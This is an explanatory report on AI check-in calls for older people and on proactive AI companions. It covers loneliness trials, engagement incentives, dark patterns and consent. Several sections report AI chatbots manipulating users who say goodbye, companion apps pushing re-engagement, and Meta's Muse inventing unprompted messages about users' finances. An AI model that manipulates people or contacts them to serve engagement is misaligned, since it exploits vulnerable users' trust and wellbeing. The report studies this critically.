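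| Trial | People | Contact | Comparison | Effect on loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murayama and Takase | 73 | Talking robot for 4 weeks | No robot | Fell 3.1 points more on a scale of 20 to 80 |
| Tang, Jiang and colleagues | 1,151 | Eight structured half-hour calls from volunteers over 4 weeks | Eight friendly calls | About 0.7 points lower at 12 months on a scale of 20 to 80 |
| Hernández-López and colleagues | 119 | Weekly half-hour calls from nursing students for 36 weeks | No extra calls | Improved significantly more |
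| ISRCTN | 400, possibly including care workers | Two AI calls a week for 12 weeks | Usual care | Publication planned by March 2027 |

The Japanese trial, which found a benefit, tested human attention delivered by a robot. Human operators working in shifts wrote the robot's replies, apart from some automatic reminders and quizzes, and relatives could also send messages through it. The benefit was smaller than the 7 points that Murayama and Takase had treated as meaningful when they planned the study.

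In the Hong Kong trial, the comparison group received the calls most like an AI check-in, in which volunteers chatted about the news, holidays or how to avoid scams. Volunteers taught the other two groups either mindfulness or behavioural activation, a method of planning rewarding activities. Both methods did better than friendly chat at reducing loneliness, but only by a quarter of the 2.86 points that the researchers consider the smallest meaningful improvement. Among people who followed the programme as planned, neither method had a significant advantage. Loneliness also fell in the comparison group, but every group received calls, so the trial can't show whether the chats helped or whether people felt better because Hong Kong was lifting its Covid restrictions.

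The Spanish trial did have such a group, so it offers better evidence that regular calls from a trained person reduce loneliness. Symptoms of depression also improved, but quality of life did not. The students had 25 hours of training and followed a script that encouraged memories and plans. Hernández-López and colleagues describe mixed results from earlier trials of human callers. Two four-week trials found reductions of about 0.5 to 1.1 points, while some other programmes showed no benefit.

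These results don't easily apply to software. The human callers in both trials talked for half an hour, while a free Joy Calls conversation lasts up to three minutes and a call in the Seoul trial centers on one to three questions. Software may be able to hold a longer conversation, but neither human-caller trial compared a person with a machine.

The Seoul trial, funded by South Korea's National Research Foundation, is the most direct test of AI calls. Everyone in the study receives usual care, including home visits and phone checks by staff, so the trial tests whether AI calls add to human care, not whether they can replace it. The trial is registered as double-blind, but recipients must know whether a machine is phoning them. They also rate their own loneliness, so those who enjoy the calls may give more favourable answers. The agent asks about medicines too, but the listed outcomes do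 not include whether people take them.

### Whether the calls catch emergencies

Chung's case remains the clearest example of a call that led to urgent treatment. Doctors told her she could have been in serious trouble if she had reached hospital any later, according to The Star's *‘They said AI saved me’* (2026). AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* includes a similar story from Dor Skuler, chief executive of Intuition Robotics. A woman repeatedly told ElliQ that she felt unwell, and the device asked whether it could tell her contact person. She went to hospital, where doctors treated her for a urinary infection that had turned into sepsis.

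Both accounts suggest that an agent can help someone reach care sooner. To learn how often this happens, researchers would need to count false alerts and all emergencies among recipients, including those the agent missed. They would also need to know who would have found help anyway. Chung might have, since her phone was within reach, and so might the woman with sepsis, who was well enough to talk.

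The timing of scheduled calls limits how much they can help in an emergency. Suppose an emergency is equally likely at any hour, and a call helps only if it comes within six hours. Two calls a week would come in time for about 7% of emergencies, because they cover 12 of the week's 168 hours. Daily calls would come in time for 25%. The agent would still have to recognise the problem, or send someone if the phone went unanswered.

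Some services wait much longer before they react to silence. In *Voice-Based Remote Care Program for Vulnerable Older Adults in a Rural Community*, Jang, Ji and colleagues studied a six-month Korean programme that combined AI calls with a smart speaker and an emergency service. Participants could ask the speaker to phone for help, but if they stopped answering its daily questions, the system flagged their case after three days unless they had chosen a different period. Three days may be soon enough to notice that someone is withdrawing, but it is far too slow a response to a fall.

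Depression and anxiety decreased during the programme, but the burden on caregivers, the main outcome, did not fall significantly. The study had no comparison group and participants received all three services together, so it can't show what the calls achieved on their own. One of the researchers works for SK Telecom, which makes the speaker.

Calls may be better at finding needs that develop slowly. In the Madrid pilot that ICT&health describes, people asked the city to follow up after nearly a third of completed conversations. Some might have contacted the city anyway, but a call that finds someone who wants help can be useful even when there is no emergency.

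### Who drops out of the evidence

Most of these studies describe people who agreed to take part, answered and did not drop out. *Who is left behind?*, by Choi, Khor and colleagues, followed 2,990 people in Jeongeup who had agreed to receive CareCall. The system called each of them 12 or 13 times over three months, and 11.2% never answered. People with lower incomes or more difficulty with daily activities were more likely never to answer. A study of call transcripts would leave out everyone in this group.

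People who lived alone or had more symptoms of depression tended to answer more calls, which suggests that the service reaches some of the people it is meant for. Smartphone owners missed more calls, yet Khor and Choi found that more engaged users were more likely to own smartphones. Both results can be true, because one study counted answered calls and the other also examined how people talked.

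Selection can make average loneliness appear to fall when nobody has become less lonely. For example, if half of 100 recipients have a loneliness score of 40 and half have a score of 60, the average is 50. If 30 of the lonelier people then stop answering and no one's loneliness changes, the average among the remaining 70 is 45.7. Comparing the two averages would show a fall of more than four points, which is larger than the effect in the Japanese trial. Comparing each person with their own earlier score avoids this error, but it doesn't show how the 30 who stopped answering are doing.

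Frequent use of a device is also unreliable evidence that it helps. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of a smart speaker became less lonely over two months. The speaker may have helped them, or people whose lives were improving may have had more energy to use it.

Randomised groups start out alike but may become less comparable as people drop out. In the Hong Kong trial, 61% of participants had dropped out by 12 months, including 70% of the mindfulness group and 50% of those who received friendly calls. The researchers ran statistical checks and found no sign that this had changed the result, but such checks rely on assumptions about people they could no longer measure. In the Spanish study, participants could be removed for not answering the volunteer's calls.

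*Automated Daily Phone Surveys in Older Adults* compared people who enrolled in a study of automated calls with others from the same large health study. Those who enrolled were younger, better educated and richer, and the researchers warn that older or poorer groups may not respond at the same high rate.

The trials in Tokyo, Hong Kong and Spain excluded people with cognitive impairment, and the one in Seoul excludes those whose impairment makes communication difficult. But *Beneficial effect of artificial intelligence care call on memory and depression* reports improvements in both among people with dementia who live in the community. The other trials offer little guidance to families of people who have begun to forget why the machine is calling.

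## Why might an agent contact people to keep them using it?

A company can profit from contacting people even when the contact doesn't benefit them. Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and in-app purchases, which all tend to bring in more when users keep coming back. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), many of these apps have sessions as long as those of games but lose a lot of users over time. Companies that run such apps therefore have a good reason to message people who have stopped using them.

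A company has the strongest incentive to keep people using its agent when it earns money from advertising, because every visit is a chance to show an ad. A subscriber who pays a flat fee brings in the same amount however often they chat, and costs more to serve if they chat a lot. But the company loses the fee if the subscriber forgets about the app and cancels.

Check-in services can have the same problem. If a council decides whether to renew a contract based on the number of completed calls, the operator gains from every answered call, including those that nobody needed. A daughter who pays for daily calls to her father may judge the service by the summaries she receives, and she gets no summary on a day without a call.

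### How a small reward for contact changes the decision

In the earlier example, the agent chose between silence, a message and a call by comparing how good each would be for the father. A message was better than silence once p, the probability that he needed help, passed 1/15. Now suppose the company adds 0.9 to the score of any contact because contact keeps the account active, even though the added 0.9 reflects no benefit to the father.

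| Option | Value to the father | Score with the company's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | −10p | −10p |
| Message | −1 + 5p | −0.1 + 5p |
| Call | −3 + 11p | −2.1 + 11p |

The agent now prefers a message to silence when −0.1 + 5p is greater than −10p, which happens when p is above 0.1/15, or 1/150. At this threshold, 149 of every 150 messages go out when the father needs nothing. Although the credit is smaller than the harm of a needless message, which is 1, it cuts the threshold to a tenth of what it was. With a credit above 1, the agent would write to him even if he was certain to be fine.

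Suppose the probability of need is 1 in 100. Silence is then worth −0.1 to the father and a message is worth −0.95, so he is better off without the message. But the credit raises the message's score to −0.05, so the agent sends it.

The threshold for calling instead of messaging stays at 1/3, because both kinds of contact earn the same credit. If the company valued a call one point more than a message, perhaps because people talk longer on the phone, the threshold would fall to 1/6.

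The father can't tell from "Good morning, how did you sleep?" whether the agent had some reason to worry or wrote only because of the credit. To find out, an outsider would need to see the agent's estimates and the payoffs the company chose.

An agent that learns from replies can come to act as if it were rewarded for keeping people using it, even if nobody wrote such a reward into the software. It counts each reply as a success but, as Tang and colleagues point out, usually learns nothing from staying silent. Its log looks the same whether the user spent the evening happily with friends or was miserable and told no one.

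Counting the people who open an app after getting a message can overstate the message's effect. Suppose 30 of every 100 users open the app within an hour of getting an evening message, but 25 of them would have opened it anyway. The message brought back five people and disturbed the other 95 without changing what they did. The company could discover this by withholding the message from a random group of users and comparing how many people in each group opened the app. But that comparison wouldn't show whether the five people were glad to get the message.

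### Meta's follow-up messages

In 2025, Meta tested chatbots that message users first, with retention as an explicit aim. The chatbots were custom characters that people make with Meta's AI Studio. Business Insider obtained guidelines from Alignerr, a data-labelling company that was helping Meta train the chatbots, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* covered the story on 3 July 2025. According to the guidelines, as quoted in Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*, the project would "provide value for users" and help "to improve re-engagement and user retention".

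The guidelines included a sample message from a film-loving character called "The Maestro of Movie Magic". In it, the character hopes that the user is having "a harmonious day", asks whether they have discovered any new soundtracks and offers suggestions for their next movie night. Nothing prompted the message except the user's earlier conversation with the character about films.

Meta limited these messages. The Decoder reports that a chatbot could write only to someone who had sent it at least five messages within 14 days, and that it could send just one follow-up. If the user ignored it, the chatbot had to stop. Engadget reports that the chatbots also had to keep a positive tone and avoid sensitive subjects unless the user had raised them.

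The limit of one unanswered message would stop the repeated messages that some companion apps send. The other condition is weaker, because a person can send five messages in a few minutes and never think of the character again. The reports describe a limit that applies when the user doesn't reply. If a user politely answers "not now", it is unclear whether the chatbot would treat this as a refusal or as a conversation to resume later.

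Meta told reporters that the messages would let people keep exploring topics that interested them. heise's *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request* points to a commercial reason, since Meta can show more advertisements when people spend more time on its platforms. Meta would not comment on whether the chatbots would carry advertising. It had switched off an earlier set of 28 AI characters at the start of that year, after a controversy in which some people found they could not block them.

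It is unclear whether Meta released the AI Studio feature to everyone. But its newer agent, Muse, also contacts people unprompted, and some of Meta's own employees have complained about it. Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) describes internal company posts about chats that seemed meant for other people and made-up information about purchases. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, relays more of these posts. One employee was asking Muse about weather and tides for fishing when it told him, unasked, what it said were his account balances at two financial companies.

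A member of Meta's Superintelligence team attributed the odd messages to built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions. These prompts seemed to make the agent hallucinate, often about money or safety. This is plausible, because a model told to start a conversation when it has no news can comply by inventing some. Few people will ignore a message about their bank balance, so an invented one could bring users back even though nobody at the company intended that.

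A Meta spokesperson replied that employees test different versions of Muse from the public ones, and that their feedback helps the company build privacy safeguards. The posts therefore can't show how often ordinary users receive such messages. Ma also reports that one employee found Muse had access to notifications on Android phones by default, while the spokesperson said Android users must opt in.

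### What companion apps do while a user is away

*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) recorded what five companion apps do when a user stops using them for a while. The apps were Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, the most widely used ones that simulate relationships and let users customise a character. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script on a newly reset phone to create an account and a character, try the free features, then pay for a subscription and cancel it. The researcher also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours, noted any notifications, then reopened the app and sent a message.

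The team looked for dark patterns, designs that steer users toward what benefits the company at the users' expense. The definition they used includes designs that do this unintentionally. They counted 276 examples across the five apps, many of them involving payment.

All five apps pushed users to come back regularly. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency the first time they opened the app each day. Others sent notifications or had their characters express worry that the user had been away. Replika also showed a "diary" of what the character had supposedly done and thought while the user was away, so there was always something new to read.

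Some of the designs concern permission to contact users. Every app had at least one default setting that worked against the user, such as notifications being switched on from the start. Linky and Paradot paid users in-app currency for enabling notifications. A user who accepts has agreed to the messages, but perhaps only for the coins, and their phone settings will look the same as those of someone who wanted to hear from the character.

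Linky went furthest, sending dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. To stop them, the user had to find at least four settings on two screens. Linky also lets users message each other, and its notifications did not make clear whether they came from a person or an AI character. Someone who would ignore a machine might open a message that seemed to come from a person.

Rauh and colleagues think that regulators could already act against some of these practices under existing law. Their method has limits, though. The Linky account was set up as a man who wanted to chat with women, and other accounts might receive different messages. An absence of 25 hours is long enough to catch a daily reminder but too short to show what an app sends after a month, when the company has more reason to win the user back. The researchers also did not test how users respond to this pressure.

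### What happens when users try to leave

De Freitas and colleagues measured an effect when companion apps tried to stop users who were saying goodbye from leaving. They did not test messages that arrive after a user has gone.

The researchers first collected 1,200 chatbot replies to farewells, 200 from each of six apps. A language model, GPT-4o, played the user, although the paper calls these "real farewells". The model exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply was emotionally manipulative, for example because it made the user feel guilty or ignored the goodbye.

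PolyBuzz gave manipulative replies to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. The sixth app, Flourish, gave none. The overall rate was 37.4% for the first five apps and 31% for all six.

Some descriptions of these results can be confusing. The paper's closing discussion rounds the figure up to "nearly half". Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) write in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* that 21% of the responses implied that the user was neglecting the chatbot, but this is 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies from the five apps.

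De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether such replies work. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and said goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned each person a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply in this experiment was plainer than in the first.

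| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| Asks whether the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
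| Pleads that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

The paper's headline result, that manipulation raised engagement "by up to 14×", comes from the second row of this table. The number of messages rose from 0.23 to 3.60, a large relative increase from a very low starting point. In absolute terms, people stayed about 80 seconds longer.

The researchers' analysis suggests that people stayed out of curiosity when the chatbot hinted it had more to say, and out of anger in several of the other cases, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, and one told the chatbot "You take care of yourself too". A company that counts messages would record these exchanges as engagement,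 and a system trained on that count would learn to send more manipulative replies.

Competition may discourage some of these replies, but probably not the one that kept people longest (see the last column of the table). People said they would be more likely to abandon an app that sent clingy or demanding replies. The "one more thing" reply, which kept them longest, did not make them significantly more likely to say they would leave.

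A chatbot can say "I have something to tell you" to keep a user who is saying goodbye, and an agent could open an unprompted message with the same line. It might work less well there, because a notification is easier to ignore than a reply in the middle of a chat. But apps have more chances to use it that way. In three sets of chatbot conversations that De Freitas and colleagues examined, users said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of cases. To influence users who leave without saying goodbye, an app has to contact them later.

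None of these experiments followed people for long enough to show whether manipulative messages make them lonelier or more dependent. De Freitas and colleagues leave the effects of repeated exposure on trust and mental well-being to future research. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which chatbots reduced loneliness and another in which heavy use increased it, but these concern chatbot use in general. Comparing users who get many messages with users who get few would not show whether the messages cause these problems, because an app may write more often to people who already depend on it. Researchers could test this better by randomly switching off re-engagement messages for some of an app's users and following both groups for several months.

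### Dark patterns in unprompted messages

In a report for the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American civil liberties organisation, Joshi and colleagues reviewed existing catalogues of dark patterns from websites, games and social media, and identified 37 patterns that could apply to chatbots. None of them involves contacting the user first, possibly because most of the catalogues come from products that the user has to open.

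Several of the patterns still fit. Joshi and colleagues include notifications and pop-ups that make one choice easier than another under "reduced friction". Their example is a ChatGPT pop-up that suggests taking a break after a long session. The button for continuing is large and black and reads "Keep chatting", while the option to stop is small plain text that reads "This was helpful". A message can therefore appear to encourage rest and still favour more use. Linky's scattered notification settings are similar, because receiving the messages takes no effort and stopping them takes several steps.

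The taxonomy also covers bad defaults, such as settings that share data unless the user objects, and gamification, such as Replika's rewards for logging in every day for a week. These rewards make reminders more effective because the app has created a reason to return, such as a seven-day streak that is about to end.

Two further patterns would be more serious in an agent that chooses when to write. One is emotional manipulation through personalisation, such as a chatbot mentioning a user's past loneliness to keep them talking. The other is targeting people when they are vulnerable. Joshi and colleagues have no evidence that companies do this deliberately, but they warn that a system optimised for engagement could end up doing it by using what users have confided. An agent with a heartbeat and a memory would be capable of this. If a user replies most readily late at night after arguing with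 their partner, an agent that learns from replies will tend to write at those times.

Joshi and colleagues note that such behaviour can come from the way a model generates text, without any designer intending it. De Freitas and colleagues could not tell whether the manipulative farewells came from the developers' instructions, from training or from a side effect of training. But the differences between apps suggest that companies have some control.

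### When people want frequent contact

Some people want an agent to write first and would be disappointed if it stopped, like the woman in Feng and colleagues' study who set a timer to wake her agent. In the app-store reviews that Rauh and colleagues sampled, users mentioned human-like behaviour more often in praise than in complaint. One reviewer liked Nomi because it "feels like a real person in real time".

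The payoff example counted a needless message as a loss of 1 point for the father. If he enjoys hearing from the agent, the same message might be a gain of 1 point. Sending a message would then be better than silence however likely he is to need it, even if the company's benefit counts for nothing. So a large number of messages doesn't prove that a company is putting its own interests first.

Frequent contact can also serve a medical purpose. A medication reminder is useful only if the person keeps using it, and the calls that reduced loneliness in the Spanish trial were weekly. Someone who is becoming depressed may withdraw from everybody, so a long silence is a good reason to get in touch. An app designed to win back users and a service designed to check on their wellbeing may therefore send much the same message after the same silence.

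Not all apps manipulate their users, either. Flourish, which presents itself as a wellness app, had no manipulative farewells in 200 attempts. It is a public benefit corporation (a company with a social purpose in its charter) and was the only one of the six apps that sold no premium extras at the time. De Freitas and colleagues included it because they expected it to behave differently, but they did not examine its notifications. One app isn't enough to tell whether its purpose, its business model or its instructions to the model made the difference. But Chai, which carries advertising and sells extras, had less than a quarter of PolyBuzz's rate of manipulative farewells, so even companies with similar incentives behave quite differently.

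The clearest way to tell wanted contact from contact that serves the company is to see what happens when the user asks for less. Suppose the father gets tired of the messages, so that a needless one again leaves him a point worse off, and there is a 1 in 100 chance that he needs help. An agent that considers only his interests will stop writing once it learns this, but one that also earns 0.9 points for each contact will keep writing.

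## What counts as consent to be contacted, and can a relative give it?

If the father in the earlier example agrees to a daily check-in call, he consents once to 365 conversations over the next year. On the premium plan of Joy Calls, which allows up to five calls a day, that could be 1,825. When he agrees, he can't know what the agent will ask or how it will interpret his answers. This example assumes he is fully able to make the decision, unlike someone whose capacity comes and goes.

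### Agreeing once to many contacts

People often agree to things they can't foresee in detail, as when someone gives a friend a key and says "drop in whenever you like." Asking the father before every call would be pointless, because the agent would have to call him to ask. So his consent has to cover a kind of contact, with limits on timing, subjects and purpose that he understands when he agrees. A service that wants to go beyond those limits needs to ask him again.

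Contact can go beyond what someone agreed to even when everyone means well. Li, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Book, On Whose Terms?*, followed an 81-year-old American woman and her son for three months. A smartwatch and 33 sensors in her apartment recorded her activity, and a language model turned the readings into a daily summary for him. She looked through a week of this material beforehand and was comfortable sharing all of it. Some weeks later, the researchers had the system point out unusual changes in her heart rate because her son, not she, wanted more explanation of her health readings. She felt that the new text made too much of brief rises and might worry him. It did not worry him, but the researchers softened the wording anyway.

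People may also want a say over particular disclosures after giving general permission. In *Privacy Perceptions in Robot-Assisted Well-Being Coaching*, Nilgar, Dietrich and Van Laerhoven (2025) showed 200 adults four videos of a client, a human coach and a robot assistant. The researchers told viewers that the client had already given the robot access to a fitness tracker. In two videos, before the coach arrived, the robot asked the client what it could share. In the other two it didn't. Viewers rated the robot's handling of private information at 4.17 and 4.75 out of 7 when it asked, and at 2.77 and 2.94 when it didn't. The client approved everything, so asking raised the ratings even though the robot held nothing back. When the robot didn't ask, a fuller explanation of the data it had collected made no significant difference. However, the viewers had none of their own data at stake.

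### Four permissions in one sign-up

Sign-up often bundles several permissions. Under Kin-nect's *Terms of Service* (2026), the buyer names the person the service will phone every day and chooses who will receive written summaries, mood classifications and alerts. The person being phoned might want only some of this.

| Permission | What it allows | Why someone might refuse only this |
|---|---|---|
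| Contact | Calls at agreed times about agreed subjects | He dislikes talking on the phone |
| Recording | The company keeps audio, a transcript or notes | He talks about other people's private lives |
| Summaries | A named person learns what he said or how he seemed | He wants to tell his daughter himself |
| Escalation | The agent alerts someone if it is concerned | He doesn't want a visit because he slept late |

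A service can offer some of these without the others. According to MyDailyCheck's *FAQ*, the company doesn't record its check-in calls and stores only whether the person answered and an address for emergencies. An agent can therefore raise the alarm about a missed call without keeping or passing on any conversation. But some refusals limit what the service can do, and the father should know this before he decides. If he won't let the service keep anything he says, it can't ask next week about the game he mentioned.

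Summaries need their own permission because they can reveal to relatives what the recipient has chosen not to tell them. Kin-nect advertises its calls with an exchange of texts in which a mother answers "I'm fine", and it promises a note on how parents "really are". The mother may be hiding an illness or may think her dizziness is her own business. She may also tell a friendly agent more than she tells her children. CCStartup quotes Heliette, a 90-year-old French user of the calling service inTouch, as saying of its AI voice, "I tell her everything". inTouch sends summaries to whoever set up the account. Its chief executive, Vassili Le Moigne, says they help families ask about stories they had never heard. Heliette may be glad of that, but a user who confides in the agent hasn't thereby agreed to let the service share what she says.

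Even an accurate summary can misrepresent someone. The woman in Li and colleagues' study complained that one of her summaries "makes it look like I do absolutely nothing". She found no factual errors when she checked that day's statements with the researchers, but the home sensors had recorded her movements in the kitchen in detail and missed most of what she did outdoors, including walking her dog. She was concerned about how the summary would look to her son. Permission to send summaries should therefore include a chance to correct them. This woman had about an hour each morning to remove sentences, and she removed ten across 90 summaries. Her son couldn't see what she had taken out, and said he would be fine with it.

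Less detailed summaries are another option. *A Glimpse, Not a Gaze* (2026) discusses AI-generated pictures that show adult children roughly how a parent is doing without showing the underlying data. These pictures could still misrepresent a quiet day, and the parent still has to agree to them.

Alerting a caregiver is easiest to handle when the person can still speak. Berlinger and colleagues say ElliQ can notify a caregiver on its own, but in the sepsis case it asked the woman before it told anyone. Permission given in advance matters most when the person doesn't answer.

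### Accepting terms, answering and not objecting

Companies often have the buyer accept terms on the recipient's behalf. Under Tendwell's *Terms of Service*, anyone who sets up its voice companion for a parent declares that they have the parent's "knowledge and consent" or legal authority to act for them. Eldering (2025) has a similar clause. This declaration may help the company if somebody complains, but it doesn't show that anyone spoke to the parent. US law has its own rules about who must consent to a call that uses an artificial voice.

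Answering the phone is even weaker evidence of consent, since people pick up to find out who is calling. If the father stays on the line for three minutes, he may be enjoying himself or waiting for a polite moment to hang up. He also can't object to a summary he doesn't know about.

People may stay silent because objecting isn't worth the effort. When the woman in Li and colleagues' study was ill one day, the summary called her "restful". She knew this was wrong but left it in, saying "why would I bother", and sent her son a message about her cough and fever. If she did nothing within the hour, the summary went to him automatically. She and her son had agreed to this default beforehand, which makes it much more defensible than a company treating silence as consent. But the default works only if the notice arrives. She didn't log in on four of the 90 days, during a period when some of the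 emails went to her spam folder.

Relatives don't always accept a refusal either. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, Tian, Dunn and colleagues (2025) interviewed 26 only children living in Europe, most of whom had parents in China. One line of reasoning was that parents who refuse monitoring may want it but not wish to burden their child. That may be true of some parents, but if relatives treat both silence and refusal as consent, a parent has no way to refuse.

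### Saying no to a friendly voice

Feng and colleagues suggested that declining an AI companion's message may feel like rejecting a person. Turning away a voice agent that asks about someone's knee and remembers their grandchildren may feel similar. LeadingAge, an American association of care providers for older people, warns that a tool that "sounds warm and friendly" can build trust quickly. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments on saying goodbye to chatbots, many users stayed polite to chatbots that were trying to keep them from leaving.

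Nilgar and colleagues found that viewers rated the robot as slightly more lifelike when it spoke without prompting, by about a quarter of a point on average. People might feel ruder refusing something that seems alive, but the researchers didn't ask anyone to refuse. Viewers gave the highest privacy rating to a robot that spoke unprompted and asked permission, so speaking first doesn't necessarily put people off. But because of the study's design, the researchers couldn't separate the effect of the robot's initiative from the effect of its explanations.

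Some people may find a machine easier to refuse than a human caller, because they can't hurt its feelings. When the journalist Joseph Cox played his mother recordings of inTouch calls, she compared them to an automated cold call, which many people have no trouble hanging up on. inTouch says on its Product Hunt page, *intouch*, that older people always know they are talking to an AI and don't mind. But inTouch sells the service, and people who minded may have stopped using it.

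Researchers could test whether a warm voice is harder to refuse by offering people the same service through either a plain recorded announcement or a warm conversational voice, then asking them in confidence whether they had wanted it. If a larger share of the people who didn't want the service had agreed to it when they heard the warm voice, that voice would be harder to refuse. Until someone runs such a test, a service shouldn't assume that a yes given in a friendly conversation was given freely.

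For many recipients, the person hardest to refuse may be the relative who arranged the calls. *I Tested The AI That Calls Your Elderly Parents* (Cox, 2025) reports that inTouch suggests a script for introducing the service, beginning "Mom, I've subscribed you". The script gives the hours of the calls and includes the line "It's important that you answer their calls", so that the child will know she is safe. A mother who then stops answering is letting down her child, even if she cares little about the machine.

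### The case for letting a relative sign someone up

Relatives have good reasons to want these services. Le Moigne told Cox that he created inTouch because he lived far from his 88-year-old mother and wanted to know she was safe on days when he couldn't call. One person Tian and colleagues interviewed said an alert would let him phone friends near his parents while an ambulance was on its way. A relative can also handle the account and payment for someone who has only a landline.

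There is also a case for starting quickly, because people may not know what they think of a service until they have used it. Li and colleagues interviewed two other older women about sample summaries, and neither objected to anything; one called herself "an open book". The researchers concluded that samples alone were unlikely to reveal real privacy concerns. A father might also turn down the calls when they are described to him but enjoy them after a few.

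This is a good argument for a short trial, but he can agree to that himself. If his daughter doesn't tell him beforehand, the company already has his number and details of his life when it first calls him. inTouch does advise buyers to explain the calls first, but its suggested script presents the subscription as settled and doesn't mention that the child will receive a summary with a label for the parent's mood. Cox's mother said she "would feel terrible" if her child used the service instead of phoning.

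Older people may also have more to lose from what a relative learns. Participants in *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring* feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving their homes. MyDailyCheck's *For Families* page advises children whose mother might say no to tell her that the service "lets you stay in your home longer". The company asks for the mother's explicit agreement on its first call. But if her child has just told her that the calls will help her stay at home, she may think that refusing them would mean having to move.

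### Why a family tie isn't enough

Someone may know a parent well and still misjudge what that parent would accept. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed ten pairs of mothers and their children, speaking to mother and child separately. The mothers received home-delivered meals, lived alone and had several chronic illnesses. Mother and child each said whether they would consider three kinds of monitoring for the mother, now or later.

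| Technology | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors at home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Web cameras | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a technology, the mother was the one who opposed it. One mother said that sensors would feel like "the Gestapo checking on her", while her daughter predicted that her mother "wouldn't mind any of it". All ten children thought their mothers would not understand the technologies, but every mother could explain them after a short description. Seven of the children did not think it important that their mother fully understand. Nine were confident they could talk her into accepting, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted."

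The sample was small, the choices were hypothetical and the researchers did not ask about phone calls, which many people would find less intrusive than a camera. But the study casts doubt on any form that relies on a child to vouch for a parent's consent. Some mothers had reasons for their choices that they might not have wanted to give their children. One told the interviewer that she was in love, and several worried about keeping a romantic relationship private.

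A daughter doesn't have the right to decide for her capable father, even if she always guesses correctly what he would want. Parents decide for young children because the children can't yet decide for themselves, but a capable father still can, however much his daughter worries. If he signed her up for daily calls and had reports on her mood sent to him, few people would think that being her father entitled him to. *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* points out that the risks and benefits of monitoring fall differently on parent and child. Here, the daughter is reassured at the expense of her father's privacy.

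He can let her make some decisions for him. If he says "set up whatever you think best, but nothing before nine", her choices within that limit have his consent. He can also appoint her formally through a power of attorney, a document that lets one person act for another, but she should still ask him while he can decide for himself. Caring Owls' *Terms of Use* let a relative control an older person's incoming calls based on an "appropriate family relationship". That service is for people with cognitive decline, and its rule would be a poor model for calls to people who can decide for themselves.

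Many of the children Tian and colleagues interviewed thought it disrespectful to install devices in secret, even for a parent's benefit. A few would install them secretly in some circumstances, and one would do it to a parent who was still mentally alert if he thought it necessary.

### A first call that accepts a partial yes

A call to ask for consent is itself made before the person has consented. ElderDial's *Terms of Service* avoid this by requiring the older person to call the company first. Making that call is a strong sign of willingness, but the requirement may exclude people who would enjoy the calls and never get round to dialling. (Under another set of terms, ElderDial (2026) has the buyer declare legal authority to act for the older person.) A gentler alternative is for a daughter to describe the service to her father and ask whether the company may phone him once. If he says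 no, she doesn't hand over his number.

The agent should call when the father is likely to be alone. In Nilgar and colleagues' study, 199 of 200 participants wanted the robot to ask permission in advance, while they were alone. The agent might begin: "Hello, I'm a computer program, not a person. Your daughter says you agreed to one call about our service. Do you have five minutes? If not, say so and I won't call again."

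If he has time, it asks about each permission in turn and waits for an answer:

- **Contact:** "Would you like me to call you for a chat? You can choose the days, or say no."
- **Recording:** "May the company keep a recording or notes? If not, we can still talk, but I won't remember what you told me."
- **Summaries:** "Your daughter would like to know how you are after each call. Should I tell her anything, or would you rather tell her yourself?"
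- **Escalation:** "If you don't answer one day, should I try again, tell someone, or leave it?"

Suppose he is happy to chat but wants to keep his daughter out of it. The service would then store a permission record like this:

| Permission | What he allowed | What stays off |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Chats on Tuesdays and Fridays after ten | Other days, and calls that sell anything |
| Recording | A note that he follows baseball | Audio, transcripts and other notes |
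| Summaries | A notice that he answered | His mood, his health and anything he said |
| Escalation | A second call after an hour, then a message to his neighbour | Alerts because he sounds sad or tired |

If he says "I suppose so", the agent asks once more in plainer words and treats a second vague answer as a no. It doesn't try to change his mind. At the end it reads the list back and asks him to say in his own words who will hear about the calls, much as Berridge and Wetle checked whether mothers understood the technologies. It also tells him that he can stop everything by saying so on any call or by ringing a number himself. MyDailyCheck lets people stop its service by replying to a text or asking their relative to cancel, so someone with only a landline would have to rely on the relative.

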